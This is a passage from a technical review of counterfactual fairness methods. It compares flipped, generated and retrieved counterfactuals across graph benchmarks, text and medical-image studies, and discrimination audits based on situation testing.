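Guo and colleagues also measured the distance between the representation of each person's true counterfactual and the representations of NIFTY's flipped record, GEAR's generated record and CAF's matches. CAF's matches were closest on average. The researchers report this result only in a chart and add that all the methods still have room to improve.

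This is the most direct evidence that retrieval on graphs can give more correct counterfactuals than flipping or generation. However, the distance is between representations, which can leave out differences between people. Suppose an encoder keeps only whether each resident of Ana's town will repay a loan. Ana won't, so any member of group 1 who won't repay has the same representation as her true counterfactual. A match who earns 20 would then get a perfect score, although her true counterfactual earns 55. Guo and colleagues also don't say whether one encoder produced all the representations. If each method used its own, the distances may be on different scales.

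### Switching off parts of CAF

To find out which parts of CAF matter, Guo and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the resulting values of δCF on the simulated graph, in percent, with standard deviations:

| Version | δCF |
|---|---|
| CAF | 7.12 ± 0.41 |
| Without the sufficiency loss | 8.31 ± 3.22 |
| Without pseudo-labels | 9.72 ± 2.05 |
| Without the invariance loss | 10.42 ± 1.98 |
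| Plain GraphSAGE | 11.76 ± 2.92 |
| Without pre-training | 13.47 ± 2.62 |

CAF uses the matches only in its invariance loss. Removing this loss undoes about 70% of CAF's improvement over GraphSAGE, and with ten runs per version the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the loss also contains the penalty that keeps content and environment perpendicular, so the matches may account for only part of the effect.

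Without pseudo-labels, CAF can search only the training set, which is half of the graph. δCF then increases, which is consistent with a smaller pool giving worse matches. Without pre-training, the first matches come from a randomly initialized network, and CAF does no better than GraphSAGE. CAF's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, also falls from 94.6 to 84.7. Retrieval seems to help only when the representation it searches with is already good.

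None of these versions tests whether matches work better than other counterfactuals. Guo and colleagues don't report a version that replaces the matches with flipped or generated records and keeps the rest of CAF the same. They also had the true counterfactuals, so they could have trained CAF on those to see how much the model could improve with better matches.

### What the two simulations have in common

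Each team tested its method on data that fit the method's assumptions. Guo and colleagues also ran GEAR on their own graph, but they don't report results for CAF on the graph that Ma and colleagues designed, where S has a small effect on labels.

Both simulations also assume that joining group 1 adds the same fixed amount to everyone's features, just as it adds 10 to everyone's income in Ana's town. Neither includes a case like the town where members of group 1 earn 110 − U, or one where changing someone's group reshuffles the ranks. A method that always shifts people by the average gap between groups would get the features right in both simulations, so we would learn nothing about how it does when that shift is wrong.

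### Rewritten restaurant reviews

With text, people can write the counterfactuals. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of the meal: food, service, ambiance or noise. In one toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," a worker asked to make the service positive would make the waiter friendly and leave the lobster and decor alone. The originals and edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five other workers checked each edit, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that it had achieved its goal.

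The reviews were edited to test methods that explain classifiers. Suppose a classifier predicts a review's star rating, and the review is edited to describe better service. The difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and edited reviews is the reference effect of better service on its prediction. An explanation method has to estimate this effect without seeing the edit.

Abraham and colleagues included a simple retrieval baseline that picks a random real review that appears to have the right ratings on all four aspects, which include food, decor and service. This baseline beat almost every specialized method, but none of the methods it was compared with generated a new review. They averaged over many reviews, fitted simpler models or altered the classifier's internal vectors, so the result doesn't show that retrieval beats generation.

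Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, made that comparison. They used language models to write counterfactual reviews and also searched a pool of about 730 real ones. Their best search used representations trained partly on counterfactuals that ChatGPT had written. The table gives the average error in the estimated effects, across five classifiers and three ways of measuring error:

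| Substitute for the human edit | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Written by ChatGPT after seeing examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Written by ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Real review found by the best search | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random real review with the right ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random real review with the right rating on the changed aspect | 0.66 | 0.54 |

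Generation clearly performed better than search. But when Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, the error of the best search fell from 0.52 to 0.09. The search could find a correct counterfactual when the pool contained one, but the real reviews rarely included anything close. Someone who searches a bank's records for Ana's counterfactual faces the same problem, but can't add the correct one to the pool.

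The test favors generation in one way, because the reference texts and the language models' texts are both edits of the original review, while a retrieved review differs in length, style and everything else the diner mentioned. The small model was also trained on pairs of originals and human edits, which are not available for a VAE that generates loan applicants. ChatGPT did almost as well without examples, but it had already been trained on a great deal of text.

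The human edits are correct counterfactuals only if the aspects don't affect each other. The workers changed one aspect and held everything else constant, but a diner with a friendly waiter might have enjoyed the lobster more or stayed for dessert. The edits resemble flips in this respect, except that they read well.

### Texts with known equations

A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), removes this assumption. It starts with equations for how concepts such as race or work experience affect each other. A language model then receives the resulting values, a template and an imaginary author, and writes the text. To get a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, recompute everything it affects and have the model write again with the same template and author. The model chooses words without randomness, so nothing changes by chance. The three datasets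 cover CVs, disease detection and workplace violence.

The ranking reversed here. Matching on representations from a model fine-tuned on the same dataset did best overall, beating methods that generate counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues still see substantial room for improvement.

One possible reason for the reversal is that the edits are harder. A language model can make a waiter friendly by rewriting a phrase. But if changing one concept on a CV also changes others, the model has to know which ones and by how much, whereas real candidates in the dataset already reflect those relationships. The researchers call their counterfactuals "silver" because they follow exactly from the equations, but the equations and texts are artificial.

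Both text benchmarks score the estimated effect on a classifier's prediction. This is a weaker test than checking whether the counterfactual is correct for an individual, because a retrieved candidate can produce the right change in the prediction without matching that individual's true counterfactual. The weaker test may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know how a model responds to race.

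When the true effects are known, researchers can also tell whether a model responds too much or too little. Fine-tuned models could track the effects of demographic concepts built into the data. Some general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, hardly responded to these concepts, and Toker and colleagues suggest that training after pretraining may be the cause.

### X-rays that change too much

Image generators can alter attributes that should stay fixed, and this failure is easy to miss in a table of numbers. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) trained a VAE on 62,336 chest X-rays to show how a patient's image would look with a different race, sex or status for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Their causal graph treats race, sex and disease as independent, so changing one should not change the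 others.

After ordinary training, the VAE often failed to make the requested change. A common remedy is to train it further with classifiers that recognize race, sex and disease, and reward it when they detect the requested values. This worked for the requested attribute but also exaggerated the others. When the VAE changed only a patient's sex, the AUROC of the disease classifier rose from 94.2 on real images to 97.8, because healthy patients looked healthier and sick patients sicker. Xia and colleagues call this *attribute amplification*.

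The reward causes the VAE to exaggerate attributes that shouldn't change. Suppose a patient has a mild effusion and the classifier gives a 65% probability of disease. If we change the patient's race, the disease label is still "yes", so the VAE gets a higher reward for pushing that probability toward 100%. Xia and colleagues fixed this by using the classifier's original probability, here 65%, as the target for those attributes. The disease AUROC after a change of sex was then 94.5, close to the value for real images.

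Images from both versions looked plausible, but using a separate network, the researchers found that images from the first version had drifted away from the distribution of real ones.

These amplified images also made poor training data. The researchers trained classifiers only on images with a changed sex and tested them on real X-rays. The AUROC for race was 75.4 with amplified images and 92.4 with corrected ones, compared with 93.8 for a classifier trained on real images. These results support the charge that generated counterfactuals can damage a model, but they also show that a better generator can remove most of the damage. When the training images had a changed race instead, the AUROC for race was only 81.2 even after the fix.

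Nobody knows what these patients would have looked like with another race or sex. The test can therefore detect a counterfactual that changes something that should have stayed the same, but it can't confirm that a counterfactual is correct. It also depends on the assumption that sex doesn't affect the disease.

Later work found related problems. *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis* (Xia, Sinclair and colleagues, 2025) reports that asking for a different left lung area can alter the whole image. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes amplification in diffusion models, which build images by gradually removing noise. Edits meant to change only a medical finding also shifted race and sex, and the paper's more selective way of steering the model suppressed much of this. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising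 Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) reports sounder counterfactuals than existing methods produce on three chest X-ray datasets. The paper also uses them to detect and reduce a medical classifier's reliance on misleading shortcuts.

### Brain scans with exact counterfactuals

Many of these evaluations use a classifier to judge the generated images. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, tested whether these classifiers are reliable. They simulated brain scans of 2,002 people, each with and without a small deformation in one region, then used two generators to add the deformation. One was a hierarchical VAE, which has several layers of latent variables, and the other was MACAW, a normalizing flow.

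The VAE's images were closer to the true counterfactuals than MACAW's, even though a classifier found the deformation in 98.0% of MACAW's images and only 83.9% of the VAE's. MACAW had also changed tissue throughout the brain, while the VAE mostly changed the correct region. In one typical scan, the distance from the true counterfactual was 203 for MACAW and 86 for the VAE.

Stanley and colleagues separate two kinds of error. If z is the true change and z̃ is the change that the generator made, they define effectiveness E and amplification A as

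$$E = \frac{\tilde{z} \cdot z}{\lVert z \rVert^2}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\lVert \tilde{z} \rVert^2 - (E \lVert z \rVert)^2}$$

A perfect counterfactual has E = 1 and A = 0. We can apply this to Ana if we add savings, also in thousands, and assume that her group doesn't affect them. Her true change is then +10 in income and 0 in savings:

| Counterfactual for Ana | Change in income | Change in savings | E | A |
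|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated by a VAE that leaks group information | +4 | +3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Real person with the right income | +10 | −8 | 1 | 8 |

The real person has the right income but not Ana's savings. Stanley and colleagues warn that scoring counterfactuals by their closeness to the original often favors those that barely change. Ana's flip would score best on such a measure.

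In the simulated scans, MACAW made more unwanted changes to brains that were far from average, perhaps because its training data included few like them. The VAE's least effective changes also tended to be in unusual brains.

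## Benchmarks on credit, bail and social-network data

Nobody knows the true counterfactuals of real borrowers or defendants, so researchers who test fairness methods on real data mostly report accuracy and the two gaps between groups, ΔSP and ΔEO. They usually give these gaps in percentage points, so a ΔSP of 5 means that the groups' rates of positive predictions differ by five points.

### Five graphs

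| Graph | People | Links | Sensitive attribute | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 22,242 | Gender | Whether a bank client is a good credit risk |
| Bail | 18,876 | 321,308 | Race | Whether a defendant released on bail is likely to commit a violent crime |
| Credit Defaulter | 30,000 | 1,436,858 or 137,377 | Age | Whether someone will default on a credit card payment |
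| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 617,958 | Region | A user's field of work |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 517,047 | Region | A user's field of work |

German Credit, Bail and Credit Defaulter (Credit) began as tables. Researchers turned them into graphs by linking people whose records were similar enough. The cutoff was 80% of the highest similarity for German Credit, 60% for Bail and 70% for Credit.

In such a graph, changing a person's features also changes their links. If Ana earned 55 instead of 45, she would resemble different people and have different neighbors, but a flip keeps her old neighbors. The links also add no information to the table, and Wang, Gu and colleagues label Bail and Credit "semi-synthetic". In the Pokec graphs, from a Slovak social network, the links are real friendships, so no formula gives the friends someone would have had in another region.

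Several papers misread the Credit label. Ma and colleagues describe the task as predicting whether a credit card is someone's "default" way of paying, and Wang, Gu and colleagues describe it similarly.

### NIFTY, GEAR and CAF compared

Guo and colleagues compared flipped counterfactuals (NIFTY), generated ones (GEAR) and retrieved ones (CAF) on the three graphs made from tables. The gaps below come from their paper. They didn't report accuracy, so the accuracy figures for NIFTY and CAF come from Li, Dong and colleagues, and those for GEAR come from Ma and colleagues.

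| Graph | Method | Accuracy (%) | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | NIFTY | 69.6 ± 1.5 | 7.74 ± 7.80 | 5.17 ± 2.38 |
| German Credit | GEAR | – | 8.60 ± 3.47 | 6.34 ± 2.31 |
| German Credit | CAF | 70.6 ± 0.3 | 6.60 ± 1.66 | 1.58 ± 1.14 |
| Bail | NIFTY | 84.1 ± 5.5 | 5.74 ± 0.38 | 4.07 ± 1.28 |
| Bail | GEAR | 85.2 ± 2.6 | 5.80 ± 1.70 | 1.90 ± 2.30 |
| Bail | CAF | 88.0 ± 0.9 | 2.29 ± 1.06 | 1.17 ± 0.52 |
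| Credit | NIFTY | 74.4 ± 1.4 | 10.65 ± 1.65 | 8.10 ± 1.91 |
| Credit | GEAR | 75.5 ± 1.1 | 10.40 ± 1.30 | 8.60 ± 1.80 |
| Credit | CAF | 75.4 ± 1.0 | 8.63 ± 2.13 | 6.85 ± 1.55 |

CAF has the smallest average gaps on every graph, but some of its leads are no larger than the spread between runs. Its lead in ΔSP is clear on Bail. On Credit, its lead of about two points is smaller than its standard deviation, but with ten runs per method it is probably not due to chance. On German Credit, CAF leads NIFTY by 1.1 points while NIFTY's results vary by 7.8, so the lead is almost no evidence that CAF is better. In ΔEO, CAF has a clear lead on German Credit, a lead over NIFTY but not clearly over GEAR on Bail, and small leads on Credit.

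The standard deviations show how much results change when training starts from different random values, but they don't include the error from testing on a limited number of people. If a model with no true gap between groups accepts 80% of 250 German Credit test clients, half from each group, its measured ΔSP will still average about 4 points, because ΔSP counts chance differences in either direction. The differences between methods on German Credit are smaller than this average.

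### Baselines from another experiment

Many of the figures that Guo and colleagues report for competing methods match previously published ones. On Bail and Credit, all 40 averages and 40 standard deviations for GEAR, FairGNN and three plain graph networks (GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN) equal those in Ma and colleagues' paper after conversion to percentages. New runs would not reproduce 80 numbers to the last digit, so these figures almost certainly come from that paper. On German Credit, the figures for the three plain networks match those first published with NIFTY, except for one number that differs by 0.02.

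The experiments used different training splits, which weakens the case for reusing published results. Ma and colleagues trained on a random 60% of people, about 11,300 defendants in Bail and 18,000 cardholders in Credit. Guo and colleagues used NIFTY's split. Li, Dong and colleagues also used that split and report that it provides labels for only 100 people in Bail and 4,000 in Credit.

The two papers also report different numbers of links in Credit, 137,377 in Ma and colleagues and 1,436,858 in Guo and colleagues. Li, Dong and colleagues list 152,377, and Wang, Gu and colleagues list 1,421,858. The two smaller counts differ by exactly 15,000, and so do the two larger ones. That is half the number of people, the difference we would expect if some papers include a link from each person to themselves and count it as half a link. Counting these self-links this way also explains why Bail has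 321,308 links in some papers and 311,870 in others. It can't explain the tenfold difference in Credit, so there seem to be two versions of that graph. If Guo and colleagues trained CAF on the larger one, they compared it with GEAR's results on the smaller one.

CAF's lead over GEAR on Bail and Credit therefore comes from comparing different experiments, and we can't tell how much of it is due to the counterfactuals. The comparison with NIFTY is more reliable, because Guo and colleagues didn't take their NIFTY figure for Bail from Ma and colleagues, who report a ΔSP of 4.7 rather than 5.74.

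How much CAF improves on an ordinary network also depends on which baseline result we use. In Guo and colleagues' table, plain GraphSAGE has a ΔSP of 8.60 on Bail, and CAF reduces it to 2.29. When Li, Dong and colleagues ran GraphSAGE themselves, its ΔSP was only 3.84 ± 1.15. In NIFTY's original experiments it was 1.82 ± 1.51, and adding NIFTY raised it to 6.43. With GCN instead of GraphSAGE, NIFTY lowered ΔSP from 8.49 to 3.16. Part of CAF's lead over NIFTY on Bail may therefore be because flips work badly with GraphSAGE on that dataset.

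### Re-balancing without counterfactuals

Li, Dong and colleagues tested whether much simpler methods could produce the same gains. *Re-weighting* multiplies each person's training loss by

$$\frac{N}{n_{y,s}}$$

where N is the number of people in the training data and n_{y,s} is the number who share the person's label and sensitive attribute. *Over-sampling* repeats people from the smaller combinations of label and group until all combinations are equally large. Neither method uses counterfactuals or adds a setting that researchers have to tune.

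| ΔSP | German Credit | Bail | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GraphSAGE | 28.17 ± 4.99 | 3.84 ± 1.15 | 15.91 ± 2.83 |
| CAF | 6.60 ± 1.66 | 2.29 ± 1.06 | 8.63 ± 2.13 |
| Re-weighting | 4.80 ± 4.50 | 0.68 ± 0.59 | 4.63 ± 1.41 |
| Over-sampling | 4.02 ± 3.87 | 1.70 ± 1.76 | 3.85 ± 2.15 |
| FairGB, blending only | 7.14 | 1.36 | 6.84 |
| FairGB | 2.19 ± 1.89 | 0.77 ± 0.52 | 1.61 ± 1.41 |

Re-weighting and over-sampling both have a lower average ΔSP than CAF on all three graphs, and re-weighting's lead on Bail and Credit is too large to be due to chance. Both methods are about as accurate as CAF, except that over-sampling is almost four points more accurate on Credit. But CAF has a lower average ΔEO than re-weighting on German Credit, at 1.58 compared with 2.24.

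FairGB uses CAF's two rules but picks partners at random. With its additional weights switched off, its ΔSP is still close to CAF's, so finding *similar* people doesn't seem necessary for reducing gaps between groups. This isn't a clean comparison, because FairGB blends records and CAF compares representations. Testing CAF with random partners would be cleaner, but neither paper reports this. The FairGB paper also reports the full method's ΔSP on Credit inconsistently, as 3.32 in its ablation table and 1.61 elsewhere.

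CAF may itself work partly by re-balancing. Suppose 900 members of group 0 and 100 members of group 1 have the same label. If each member is matched with ten from the other group, each member of group 1 serves as a match 90 times on average, and each member of group 0 about once. The smaller group therefore has far more influence on the invariance loss than its size suggests, whether or not the matches are good counterfactuals.

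### Accepting almost everyone

A bank can eliminate both gaps by accepting every applicant. On German Credit, where 700 of the 1,000 clients are good risks, this gives an accuracy of 70% and an F1 score of 82.4, compared with 70.6% and 82.2 for CAF.

None of these papers reports acceptance rates, but we can estimate them. If a is a model's accuracy, F its F1 score and π the share of people whose true label is positive, then the share it accepts is

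$$\frac{F(1-a)}{1-F} + (1-a) - \pi$$

With the averages that Li, Dong and colleagues published for German Credit, and assuming that 70% of test clients are good risks, this gives:

| Method | ΔSP | Estimated share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GraphSAGE | 28.2 | 79% |
| NIFTY | 7.7 | 76% |
| CAF | 6.6 | 95% |
| Re-weighting | 4.8 | 90% |
| Over-sampling | 4.0 | 97% |
| FairGB | 2.2 | 98% |

These estimates are rough because they use averages over runs, but a model that refuses only one client in 50 leaves little room for a gap in acceptance rates between groups. Every method that lowered ΔSP, except NIFTY, also accepted many more people than plain GraphSAGE did. A bank would probably not use a model that approves nearly all of its bad risks, even if its ΔSP is low.

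The problem is milder on Credit. About 78% of its cardholders don't default, so predicting "no default" for everyone is more accurate than plain GraphSAGE (75.8%), NIFTY or CAF. FairGB reaches 79.4% accuracy. By the same formula, it gives a positive prediction to about 87% of people, compared with 73% for both CAF and GraphSAGE.

### Social networks and newer methods

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested Fairwos, which searches for matches without knowing S, on six graphs. Two of these, NBA and Occupation, have real links from Twitter. NBA covers 403 basketball players, with nationality as S and an above-average salary as the label. Occupation covers 6,951 users, with gender as S, and the task is to tell computer scientists from psychologists. Occupation comes from a 2024 paper by Qian and colleagues, which proposes a new benchmark because existing datasets for fair graph learning have shortcomings.

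| Graph | ΔSP, plain GCN | ΔSP, Fairwos | ΔEO, plain GCN | ΔEO, Fairwos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 5.69 ± 0.22 | 5.06 ± 1.42 | 3.42 ± 0.55 | 3.91 ± 0.88 |
| Credit | 11.63 ± 4.25 | 9.22 ± 5.44 | 9.58 ± 3.83 | 7.55 ± 4.85 |
| Pokec-z | 8.11 ± 0.44 | 5.03 ± 1.70 | 6.41 ± 0.47 | 4.96 ± 2.02 |
| Pokec-n | 1.39 ± 0.84 | 1.25 ± 0.78 | 2.57 ± 1.19 | 1.83 ± 1.03 |
| NBA | 28.34 ± 3.86 | 10.16 ± 5.20 | 23.70 ± 4.88 | 7.16 ± 4.83 |
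| Occupation | 28.56 ± 0.56 | 25.16 ± 1.31 | 17.10 ± 1.53 | 13.34 ± 1.95 |

Fairwos clearly lowers ΔSP on Pokec-z, NBA and Occupation. On the other three graphs, the change is within the noise. Changes in accuracy range from a 0.2-point drop to a 2.7-point gain.

The NBA result comes from a test set of only about 100 players. If half of them belonged to each group and half got a positive prediction, a model with no true gap would still have an average ΔSP of about 8 points by chance. Fairwos may therefore have removed nearly all of the measurable gap, but the test can't distinguish it from any other method with a ΔSP below about 10 points.

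Wang, Gu and colleagues compare Fairwos only with methods that also work without S, so we can't tell from their results whether Fairwos's matches are better or worse than CAF's matches, GEAR's generated records or NIFTY's flips.

Wo and colleagues tested Fair-ICD, which replaces neighbors with matches from the other group, only on Pokec-n. With GCN, it reduced ΔSP from 3.75 ± 0.94 to 0.67 ± 0.39 and ΔEO from 2.93 to 0.82, while accuracy rose slightly from 68.6% to 69.1%. NIFTY had a ΔSP of 1.22 ± 0.94. With five runs per method, Fair-ICD clearly improves on plain GCN, but it may not have a real lead over NIFTY in ΔSP. FairVGNN, which masks features related to S, had a slightly lower ΔSP than Fair-ICD with GraphSAGE (1.12 compared with 1.22).

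Wo and colleagues give the same scores for rewiring neighbors and for the complete method, so we can't separate the effect of the matches from that of Fair-ICD's adversary. The baseline is again uncertain, since plain GCN has a ΔSP of 3.75 on Pokec-n in their paper and 1.39 in the Fairwos paper, where the network doesn't receive S. Omitting the region column might explain much of that difference, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

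Some newer work uses counterfactuals that don't describe people at all. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (2026), report that their method, FairSNR, outperforms existing ones in both fairness and predictive performance on real graphs. FairSNR takes a person's representation c and adds a shift chosen by a second network, which gives an altered representation c̄. It then trains the classifier to predict the right label from c and a different label from c̄. The aim is a high value of

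$$P(Y=y \mid C=c) - P(Y=y \mid C=\bar{c})$$

If the true label has probability 0.9 given c and 0.2 given c̄, the value is 0.7. Under certain causal assumptions, this is the probability that the representation is both necessary and sufficient for the label. The formula does not include S, and FairSNR relies on an adversary to remove S. FairSNR's scores are therefore not evidence about which way of finding a person's counterfactual is best.

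### Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness

Lucas Rosenblatt and Teal Witter have argued that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to *demographic parity*, which means a ΔSP of zero. Ricardo Silva, one of the researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, has replied that they are not equivalent. If they were, a table of ΔSP values for these benchmarks would already measure counterfactual fairness.

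Counterfactual fairness leads to parity in Ana's town. A decision based only on U is counterfactually fair, and U has the same distribution in both groups, so the groups get equal rates of positive decisions.

But this can fail when the people in a dataset were selected. Suppose the bank that has lent to everyone earning at least 50 now lends only to people whose U is at least 50. The new rule is counterfactually fair. But among the bank's past borrowers, it accepts everyone from group 0 and only 59% of group 1, so ΔSP is 41 points. The Bail graph is also a selected sample.

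Parity is even weaker evidence of counterfactual fairness. In Ana's town, the lender with minimum incomes of 50 for group 0 and 60 for group 1 has a ΔSP, ΔEO and δCF of zero. In a second town, members of group 1 earn 110 − U, and the richer half of each group still repays its loans. The same lender's ΔSP and ΔEO are zero there too.

But in the second town, everyone in the richer half of one group would have been in the poorer half of the other group, so every decision would change and δCF is 1. We could not distinguish a perfectly fair lender from a completely unfair one using any statistic calculated from the records, labels and predictions.

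We could rule out the second town by assuming that people keep their rank when their group changes. Accepting the same top share of each group would then satisfy both standards. So parity can amount to counterfactual fairness in some cases, but this depends on the causal assumption, which we can't test with a benchmark table.

### Estimating δCF on real graphs

Guo and colleagues measured δCF only on simulated data. Ma and colleagues also reported it for Bail and Credit, where GEAR scored 0.003 and 0.001 and NIFTY with GraphSAGE scored 0.013 and 0.004. The causal model that they fitted for this purpose changes a person's features by the average difference between the groups:

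$$x' = x + \mathbb{E}[X \mid S = 1-s] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s]$$

For Ana, this gives an income of 55 whether members of group 1 earn U + 10 or 110 − U, so the δCF of the lender in the second town would be 0 instead of 1.

The formula also attributes every difference between groups to S, and it can give categorical variables impossible values. If we code district A as 0 and district B as 1, the group averages are 0.1 and 0.9, so Ana's counterfactual district is 0.8. Someone from group 0 who already lives in district B would get 1.8.

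Ma and colleagues then draw new links with a formula like the one in their simulation, fitting only the weight on belonging to the same group. As printed, the formula again produces far too many links. On Credit, it would create millions of links between the age groups, while the actual graph has 16,627. Fitting a formula also seems unnecessary, because the links in Bail and Credit follow a known similarity rule that the researchers could have applied to the new features.

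They tried other causal models and reported that the results were generally consistent, so GEAR's lead is less likely to depend on one particular formula. But if GEAR and the fitted model both treat a correlation with S as an effect of S, their results can still match.

The measured benefit of generating counterfactuals is small. When Ma and colleagues replaced GEAR's generated records with plain flips, δCF rose from 0.003 to 0.007 on Bail and from 0.001 to 0.004 on Credit, an increase of three to four changed predictions per thousand. NIFTY's average ΔSP was lower than GEAR's in the same experiments (4.7 versus 5.8 on Bail and 9.4 versus 10.4 on Credit), but both differences are within the noise.

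## Audits that compare matched people

Benchmarks measure how a model's results differ between groups, but a woman who was refused a loan needs evidence about her own case. One way to get it is to find similar men and check what the bank decided about them.

US regulators and data miners compared matched people before anyone trained a graph network on matches. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), issued by the FFIEC, the council that coordinates US bank examinations, describe how to compare applicants' files. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) automated a similar comparison in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, twelve years before CAF appeared.

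### Situation testing

Situation testing began as a legal method that compares pairs of similar people who differ in a sensitive attribute. Luong and colleagues search for such people in a dataset of past decisions. For each member of the disadvantaged group, they find the k most similar people in that group and the k most similar people in the other group. The test statistic is

$$\Delta p = p_{own} - p_{other}$$

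where p_own and p_other are the shares of the two neighborhoods that the bank refused.

Suppose Ana's bank leaves decisions to its loan officers, and one of them refuses her. The bank also refused eight of the ten members of group 0 who are most similar to her, but only three of the ten most similar members of group 1. Δp is then 0.5. To check whether chance could explain such a gap, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, compute a lower limit:

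$$\Delta p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_{own}(1-p_{own}) + p_{other}(1-p_{other})}{k}}$$

For Ana the limit is 0.18, which is above zero, so the gap is statistically significant. If the bank had refused six of the ten members of group 1, Δp would be 0.2 and the limit would be −0.13, so chance could explain the gap.

The search doesn't use the bank's decisions, so it can return people the bank treated differently from Ana. CAF's same-label rule would exclude those people if the label were the bank's decision.

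Luong and colleagues also used their matches to improve training data. They changed the decisions made about people the test had identified as victims of discrimination, then trained a classifier on the corrected records. CAF, in contrast, takes the labels as given.

The result depends on how the auditor measures similarity. Alvarez and Ruggieri use the same measure as Luong and colleagues, which averages the differences across all features with equal weight, however little a feature matters to the decision. *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) calls the need to define a distance a drawback, and describes an algorithm by Lenders and Calders that learns the weights from data.

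### Searching around a computed counterfactual

Now suppose the bank replaces its loan officers with a single income threshold of 50. Ana's neighbors in both groups earn about 45, so the bank refuses all of them and Δp is 0. Like the flip test, situation testing does not detect that group membership has lowered Ana's income, because it holds income constant.

Alvarez and Ruggieri's *counterfactual situation testing* changes where the second search starts. They first compute the person's counterfactual from a structural causal model, then look for real people in the other group who resemble that counterfactual. Ana's own-group neighbors still earn about 45, but her other-group neighbors earn about 55. The bank accepted all of the other-group neighbors, so Δp is 1. The method uses a generated counterfactual to retrieve people, and the decisions it compares come from real records.

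They tested both methods on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, whose data included a financial penalty for being a woman, and on Kusner and colleagues' law school data. For the law school, they kept the original causal model and invented a highly selective admission rule based on grades and test scores. These are the numbers of people flagged with k = 15, with statistically significant cases in brackets:

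| Who was tested | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| Women applying for loans | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Nonwhite law applicants | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Women applying to law school | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |
| Nonwhite women applying to law school, as one group | 14 (14) | 130 (130) |

The counterfactual version found about five times as many cases among the loan applicants and eight times as many among nonwhite law applicants. Among women applying to law school, it found only one more case, and fewer significant ones. When S has little influence on the features in the causal model, a person's counterfactual is close to their actual record, so both searches return mostly the same people.

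In the loan data, the extra cases come from comparing the women with higher-earning men. In the cases that only the counterfactual version flagged, the bank had refused 92% of the women's female neighbors, who earned about $86,300 on average. It had also refused 99% of men with similar finances, so ordinary situation testing did not flag these cases. The men near the women's counterfactuals earned about $96,900, and the bank had refused only 5% of them.

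The 55 cases that ordinary situation testing found are more puzzling, because the simulated bank never uses gender. It approves anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeds $225,000, so a man and a woman with the same finances always get the same answer. By the standard of equal treatment, all 55 cases are false alarms.

Imperfect matching explains why these 55 women were flagged. Their female neighbors averaged about $224,800 on the bank's formula and their male neighbors about $227,900, on opposite sides of the cutoff. The confidence limit doesn't prevent this error because it accounts for chance in the decisions but not for a systematic difference between the two groups of neighbors. The counterfactual version also flagged all 55 women, so they may have a valid complaint that gender affected their finances, but not that the bank treated equal finances unequally.

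The number of cases also depends on k. With k = 250, ordinary situation testing flagged 204 women and the counterfactual version flagged 534. As k grows, the neighborhoods expand until they include everyone in each group, and the test becomes a comparison of overall refusal rates.

Because Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the equations for the loan data, they could also check each woman against her own counterfactual. The bank would have accepted 376 of the women it refused if they had been men. Adding each woman and her counterfactual to the neighborhoods raised the number of cases found from 288 to 420, which included all 376. In the other 44, the neighborhoods differed although the bank would have made the same decision about the woman if she had been a man. Alvarez and Ruggieri count these as discrimination by a counterfactually fair model, typically near the cutoff. But if the counterfactuals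 are correct, they are evidence about the women's neighbors rather than the women themselves.

The number of victims found in the law school data also depends on the choice of sensitive attribute. The researchers counted only 8 nonwhite women as victims of both kinds of discrimination when they tested race and gender separately, but found 130 when they treated nonwhite women as a single group. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that EU law recognizes only the approach that tests race and gender separately.

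Finding more cases is an improvement only if the causal model is right. Suppose members of group 1 earn 110 − U, but the auditor believes they earn U + 10. For a member of group 0 who earns 35, the auditor would search around an income of 45 and find only refusals, although the true counterfactual earns 75 and would get a loan. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect the parties to a dispute to agree on a causal model, and they consider it secondary whether that model is true, but a bank that disagrees with the model would probably not consider this secondary.

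An auditor can instead try many causal graphs. Valério and colleagues did this with data on criminal defendants and census incomes, and report that they could still detect well-known biases with high confidence, even with few assumptions about the graph.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also concede that this test for indirect discrimination can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because the causal model already assumes that S affects the features. They treat a flagged case as initial evidence. The bank can then reply that it has a legitimate business need for salary data.

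### Invented applicants and real decisions

In fictitious-applicant tests, the auditor invents the applicants, but an employer or lender makes real decisions about them. In a correspondence study, researchers send applications that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name. In an audit study, trained testers with similar profiles approach the organization in person.

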